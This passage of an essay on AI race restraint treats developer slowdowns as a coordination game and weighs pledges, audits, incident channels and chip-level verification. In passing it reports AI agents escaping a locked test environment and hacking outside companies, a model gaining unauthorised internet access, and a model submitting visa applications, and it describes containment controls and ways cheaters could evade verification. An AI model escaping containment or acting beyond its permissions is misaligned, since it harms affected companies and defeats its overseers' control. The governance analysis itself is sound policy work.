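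If sincere, these answers support the view that restraint is a coordination problem. But a developer that intends to race could give the same answer, and would gain if its rivals believed it and slowed down.

Developers' payoffs may also differ. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower pace that September. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position is worth more to the leader than to a company that hopes to overtake it.

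Calls for regulation are also consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called for regulation in writing within five weeks. Players in a prisoner's dilemma want binding rules because they would otherwise cheat, but players in a coordination game may also want them if they doubt that everyone will comply.

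Whether restraint is a coordination problem may also depend on the kind of restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access whatever other companies did, but wrote that common limits on the rate of progress would need coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he still wanted companies to slow down. A developer with these views might treat a joint slowdown as a coordination game but want to avoid a complete stop even if its rivals agreed to one.

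### Turning one game into the other

In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint requires changing the payoffs. At a disaster rate of 0.2, a firm that races alone gains five years' worth of current profit compared with stopping, so a guaranteed penalty larger than that would make stopping the best choice whatever its rival did. Rewards can also work. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader in a technology race shares other discoveries with the laggard, which agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology.

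Repeated dealings can change the payoffs without an outside enforcer. Suppose two developers each decide, for every generation of models, whether to hold back or race. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. After each generation, there is an 80% chance of another.

In a single generation, racing is always better. Over several generations, we can compare a developer that always races with one that holds back until its rival races, and races from then on.

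| This developer | Its rival | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back until the rival races | Holds back until the rival races | 15 |
| Holds back until the rival races | Always races | 4 |
| Always races | Holds back until the rival races | 8 |
| Always races | Always races | 5 |

If these are the only two strategies, this is a coordination game with a required confidence of 1/8. Askell and colleagues similarly note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can resemble a stag hunt. Repetition makes restraint possible, but each developer still needs to believe that the other is following the conditional rule.

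The rule works only if the future matters enough, which here means the chance of another generation must be at least 1/3. If a developer can race for one extra generation before its rival finds out, the minimum rises to 0.58. A sudden breakthrough that gave one company a lasting lead could end the repeated game. Askell and colleagues warn that rapid progress would make the situation more like a one-off game.

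*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can pause and resume at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. The paper considers equilibria in which each firm's behaviour depends only on current capabilities and safety. At low levels of risk, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing (slowing down enough for safety to keep up) are equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. Shared belief therefore matters most at intermediate levels of risk.

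Greater danger, more patient firms and faster safety research all favour pacing. However, racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities until they deploy a model, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### Six developers

With more developers, the result depends on how many have to take part. Suppose six developers are considering restraint, and each one that holds back succeeds if at least four of the other five do too. If a developer thinks that each of the others is 90% likely to join, independently, it can expect success with probability

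5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.92.

If all five have to join, the probability is only 0.9⁵, or 0.59.

| What a developer believes about the other five | Chance that at least four join | Chance that all five join |
|---|---|---|
| Each is 95% likely to join | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Each is 90% likely to join | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Each is 80% likely to join | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Every number from none to five is equally likely | 0.33 | 0.17 |

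If developers must be 75% confident of success before holding back, and each thinks every other developer is 90% likely to join, they can hold back when one refusal is tolerable but not when everyone is needed. If they would all join or all refuse together, for example because their decisions all depend on whether a law passes, the chance of success is 90% in both cases.

The last row shows the uniform belief that a player at the threshold holds in a global game. Under this belief, two of the six possible numbers mean success, so restraint is selected only if the required confidence is below 1/3. Developers that have only private impressions of conditions may therefore race even when a credible public plan would let them hold back.

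How many developers must hold back depends on what the others could do. If a single company that continued could cause the disaster or take the whole market, all of them must hold back. It may be enough for four or five to do so if the others are far behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A plan that required all 72 to hold back would have little chance of success.

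### Danger, intentions and compliance

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe. In the two-firm model, a developer that puts the disaster rate at 0.6 would hold back if it expected its rival to, but a rival that puts the rate at 0.2 would race anyway. The first developer therefore has to judge both how dangerous the technology is and how dangerous its rival thinks it is.

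A public incident can help with both. In July 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies. Every developer could see this and know that the others had seen it too. They could still draw different conclusions, for example that it was just one company's mistake. Amodei argued against that reading and urged every leading developer to act as if the incident had happened at its own company.

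Developers also need to know whether their rivals intend to hold back and whether they have done so. In *Racing to Ruin*, when the danger is high enough and each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both firms stop in every equilibrium. A firm can safely stop first because its rival will see this and follow.

Delays make this harder, especially if some rivals might never stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other would ever stop, and if the other does stop, the firm finds out only after a random delay. With a disaster rate of 0.6 and the other rates as before, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these results.

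| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What is possible in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| More than 32 months (up to five years) | Stopping together or racing forever |
| 10 to 32 months | Only racing forever |
| Less than 10 months | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

Faster news is harmful at first because it gives each firm a reason to keep racing until it sees the other stop. If news travels faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will soon follow. If both firms were certain the other would follow, racing forever would be an equilibrium only if news took more than about eight years to arrive on average. In this example, doubt about the rival's intentions therefore hinders restraint more than slow detection alone.

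### When knowing more about rivals raises risk

Information about rivals' progress can have the opposite effect from information about their restraint. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level.

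A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What the teams know | High enmity, capability matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, capability matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0 | 0.50 |
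| Only their own capability | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 |

In the first case, teams that know neither team's capability take full precautions, because a small cut in safety improves their chance of winning too little to justify the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, so disaster is most likely when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so disaster is most likely in a close race. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would cut its own precautions to overtake it.

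Ignorance is safest in both cases, but public knowledge is worse than private knowledge only in the first. Armstrong and his co-authors themselves found this exception, which occurs when enmity and μ are both low.

Their model also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. If one state leads by k after subtracting its spending on safety, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, the probability is 62% if m = 1 and 99% if m = 10. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one Armstrong and his co-authors describe.

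Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is high, meaning that small leads matter a lot. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut precautions to win. When small leads matter less, the first effect outweighs the second. False beliefs about a rival can also drive a race. The paper cites Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

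It's not clear how decisive small leads are in AI. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect them to matter more when a technology is a new version of an existing one, which fits the way companies improve their models. But Askell and colleagues note that AI development may be a race with no finishing line, in which case a small lead at any one time wouldn't win it.

Both information models leave out the coordination problem. The teams choose their safety levels once, without seeing or responding to each other's choices, and each version has a single symmetric equilibrium. The models therefore can't show whether developers that learn about each other would find it easier to agree on restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms do respond to each other, hidden capabilities make restraint harder.

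The effect of disclosure therefore probably depends on what it reveals. Proof that a rival has kept to an agreed pace makes restraint safer, but news that the rival is only a month behind may tempt the leader to take less care over safety. It can be hard to reveal one without the other, because an inspector who checks that a company hasn't trained a stronger model also learns how strong its current one is.

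## Pledges, audits and verification among AI developers

A developer that would hold back if its rivals did needs evidence about what they will do. In late 2026, developers and governments produced a good deal of possible evidence, including a White House accord, an international declaration and a joint statement by two competitors. Such a disclosure helps developers coordinate if they can all see it, have reason to believe it, and can tell from it how the others will behave. Many disclosures are public but reveal little about anyone's future behaviour.

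### Why a vague text can fail to coordinate anyone

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", shutdown mechanisms and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French group CeSIA objected that the text is too weak.

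The French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Canadian and Dutch governments posted the declaration on their own websites, so it is close to common knowledge that everyone signed. But a company can comply with the text either by withholding every model that fails an outside test or by rarely finding testing appropriate. Since no signatory can rule out that others will do the latter, it isn't common knowledge that they will all hold back unsafe models.

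A signature is also weak evidence if developers would sign regardless of what they intended to do. Suppose a developer is initially 60% confident that a rival will hold back. The table uses made-up signing rates to show how much the rival's signature should change that confidence.

| Text | Rivals that will hold back sign | Rivals that won't hold back sign | Confidence if the rival signs | Confidence if it refuses |
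|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 95% | 80% | 64% | 27% |
| Specific, with a deadline and a penalty | 90% | 30% | 82% | 18% |

If the required confidence is 75%, only the specific text is enough. Refusing to sign the vague text is more informative than signing it. The absence of Google and Meta from the Paris Call may therefore be more informative than the signatures on it, although both had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier and may simply have preferred an American agreement.

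Vagueness makes it easier to get signatures. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg describing the White House accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on. But people who agree on a text may expect it to lead to different things. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei also stressed that the accord was only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

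### Conditional pledges and assurance contracts

A developer that promises to hold back whatever happens may end up doing so alone. It can avoid this by promising to hold back only if its rivals do. If two developers both make this promise and keep it, they could both hold back, but they could also both race, because neither developer's condition would be met. The promises make it safe for one developer to hold back first if the other can see this and respond. If both have to decide at the same time, they still face the original coordination game.

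One way to avoid circularity in conditional pledges is to make each pledge depend on something that everyone can check beforehand. For example, six companies could each publish this sentence: "We will train no model above the agreed size from 1 March if all six of us have published this sentence by 1 February." On 1 February, each company would know whether its pledge applied, and would know that the others knew. Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates with exact copies of itself, avoids circularity in much the same way.

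A pledge that binds only if enough parties sign is called an assurance contract. Lewis's millionaire offered the opposite, since he kept any money that arrived even if one of the thousand men sent nothing. If he had promised refunds and the men had trusted him, each could have sent his $10 without risking it.

A developer with the stakes of the high-risk Act/Wait game gets 0 if it doesn't sign an assurance contract, or if it signs and too few others do. It should therefore sign if it is at least 75% confident that the others would comply once the contract took effect, however unlikely it thinks the contract is to take effect. The contract removes the risk from too few developers signing, but those who sign could still cheat. If all six developers must comply, 95% confidence in each of the other five is enough, as before, but 90% isn't.

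The drafters also have to choose how many signatures to require. If each of the six companies would sign with probability 0.9, independently, a contract that needs all six signatures comes into force 53% of the time, and one that needs five comes into force 89% of the time. The lower requirement prevents a single holdout from blocking the contract, but it also tempts each company to stay out and let the other five hold back.

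OpenAI has published conditional pledges that are harder to check. In its *Charter* (2018), it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but two companies could easily disagree about whether a project had reached that point. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rivals can infer that cutting corners may not give them a lasting advantage, but the provision also allows one company's lapse to spread to others.

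### The White House accord and its dates

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) contains long extracts from it. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
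- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord's stated purpose is to give confidence to "each company, its customers, and the public", a list that does not include rivals. The extracts contain no limit on the pace of development, although the meeting followed suggestions from technology leaders that the industry should slow down. A company can benefit from better controls whatever its competitors do, so the accord mostly covers steps that need little coordination. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and they could use those meetings to negotiate more demanding commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the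 accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published the list below. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the commitments remain voluntary. The last column is an estimate of what a rival could learn if a company kept its promise.

| Deadline | Commitment | What a rival could learn |
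|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the team exists, if the company announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Perhaps the auditor's name, but not its findings |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The company's plans, in as much detail as it chooses |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Nothing certain, unless the company publishes them |
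| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee | That the meeting took place, if the company announces it |

The dates are an improvement because everyone can see when a company misses one. Before December, a company that had announced nothing might still have been preparing, but if it has published no roadmap by 1 January, it has missed the deadline. Rivals therefore have reason to be more confident that the others will hire auditors and publish plans, but little reason to be more confident that anyone will hold back a model.

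### What an audit can tell a rival

Even a published audit result helps only if the auditor would have failed a company that broke the rules. The table again starts from 60% confidence in each rival. The last column assumes that all five rivals pass and that the auditors' errors are independent.

| Auditor | Compliant companies that pass | Non-compliant companies that pass | Confidence in one rival that passes | Confidence in all five |
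|---|---|---|---|---|
| No published result | – | – | 60% | 8% |
| Lenient | 98% | 80% | 65% | 11% |
| Careful | 95% | 20% | 88% | 52% |
| Very careful | 95% | 5% | 97% | 84% |

A careful audit is enough with one rival, but a very careful one is needed when all five must comply. The figures would be less reliable if the companies shared an auditor, because one flawed method could then wrongly pass all of them.

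Under the accord, the audit reports go to each company's board. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Until somebody publishes a result, rivals are in the first row of the table, even if every audit is excellent.

A government that received all six reports could announce that all six companies had met the standard without revealing the details. This would work like the coordinator's "go" message to the twenty agents. US officials already have some of the necessary access. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let them evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

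The rules for such reviews have been less open. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and objected to a confidential process. A developer that doesn't know what the reviewers test learns little from hearing that a rival's model passed.

### Safety frameworks and OpenAI's pause

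A company that publishes a safety framework describes which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model fails. This reveals more about its plans than signing a vague text would, but the company can usually rewrite the framework on its own and judges for itself whether it has complied. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Rivals that read about this have reason to doubt that a company will follow its written rules.

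A company's past behaviour may be better evidence. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, it explained the pause and described the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

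Outsiders could not easily have confirmed the pause from OpenAI's public activity. On 29 September, during the pause, OpenAI signed the White House accord and presented many new products. A rival that first read about the pause in November would have been too late to respond by pausing too.

Still, losing eleven days of frontier training is more persuasive than a promise, and OpenAI had announced a separate two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. Rivals can reasonably conclude that OpenAI will stop training for a while when its own containment fails. The pauses are much weaker evidence of whether it would slow down for months, with its models under control, because other developers had agreed to slow down too.

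### Incident channels

Developers that learn about each other's accidents may come to agree on how dangerous the technology is. In October, the Trump administration's AI task force told companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The directive followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force is also planning a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and its leaders have said they won't tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

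A period without reported incidents is stronger evidence of safety when companies report more reliably. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of a serious incident in some period. If it reports 60% of incidents and has reported none, there is still a 29% chance that it had one. If it reports 95% of them, the chance is 5%. Penalties for late reports could raise the reporting rate, but a company that expects punishment for the incident itself has a reason to hide it.

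Rivals learn nothing directly from reports that go only to the government. The government would have to pass on at least a summary and let every company know that the others had received it.

A reliable private message can be enough for two parties, as it was for the generals, so a channel between two governments doesn't need an audience. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States had announced a dialogue and an incident channel with China. If an AI agent from one country broke into a system in the other, a quick message might keep the victim from treating an accident as an attack. Both sides would first need to agree on which incidents to report and how to recognize a genuine message.

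The two governments have been less clear about restraint. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026) reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included this. Both sides know they discussed AI, but an outsider can't tell whether they agreed on the same thing. A developer in either country has little reason to expect those in the other to slow down.

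### The joint statement on cryptography

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reported that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, but both now plan to switch to the newer US post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

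The Record (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so readers don't have to rely only on the companies' word. The statement also commits both companies to an action by a particular date, so others can later judge whether they kept to it.

Keeping the methods secret is at least partly a coordination problem, because if one company published the details, the other would protect little by staying silent. Each now has good reason to believe that the other will stay silent, but neither can stop a third developer from finding and publishing the same weaknesses. Nothing in the statement indicates whether either company will slow the development of models that can make such discoveries.

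### Checking how developers use their chips

Training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips, which are easier to monitor than intentions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development without revealing sensitive information. It identifies six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

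A developer that cheats has to get past every check. If six independent checks each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. But some methods of cheating would defeat several checks at once. A secret data centre with unmonitored chips could escape all three hardware checks, and at least one of the other three would then catch it 88% of the time. Extra checks also raise more false alarms. If each check had a 2% false alarm rate, an honest developer would face at least one false alarm 11% of the time. The parties would therefore need a way to investigate alarms before anyone abandoned the agreement.

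Monitoring of this kind shows what rivals are doing now, which is often more useful than knowing what they promise to do. When a training run lasts for months, the other parties also have time to respond before it ends. However, a limit on computing power doesn't cover better algorithms, which could let a developer advance without using more chips.

It also matters whether both sides know about the monitoring. Suppose two governments watch each other only by spying. Each might be 95% sure that the other is complying, but not know whether the other is as confident in return. Each might then expect the other to abandon the agreement out of mistaken suspicion. An inspection system that reports to both governments would remove much of this doubt.

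No such system exists yet. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined cheating, and that they need safeguards against abuse. For now, verification of computing can't give rivals much confidence, although work on it could make a future pledge easier to believe.

### The case against disclosure

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. An audit may reveal trade secrets or how narrow the leader's advantage is, and details of security controls can help attackers. The usual response is to let a trusted party see the evidence and publish only the conclusion, as Britain's agency did with the cryptographic weaknesses. This protects secrets well, but others must then trust the inspector, and foreign rivals may not trust a government that favours its own companies.

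Antitrust law is a more serious obstacle to agreements on pace, because competitors that agree to delay better products could look like a cartel. One response is to involve the authorities from the start. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two main US antitrust agencies, helps lead the task force. His involvement may make a challenge from the agency less likely, but it doesn't exempt an agreement from antitrust law, and customers or competitors could still sue. Sharing information about safety incidents is probably less risky than agreeing on release dates. In 2014, the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

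False reassurance seems the hardest objection to answer. If six companies pass audits that all miss the same danger, they may all become more confident and release models that each would have held back alone. Publishing what the auditors tested, what they could not test and how often companies fail would help others judge how far to trust a pass. Auditors also need someone who will act on bad findings. According to the New York Times, staff at OpenAI had already given warnings, and executives set them aside. The accord's independent board committees are meant to prevent this, but the companies have so far promised only to aim for a first meeting by the end of January.
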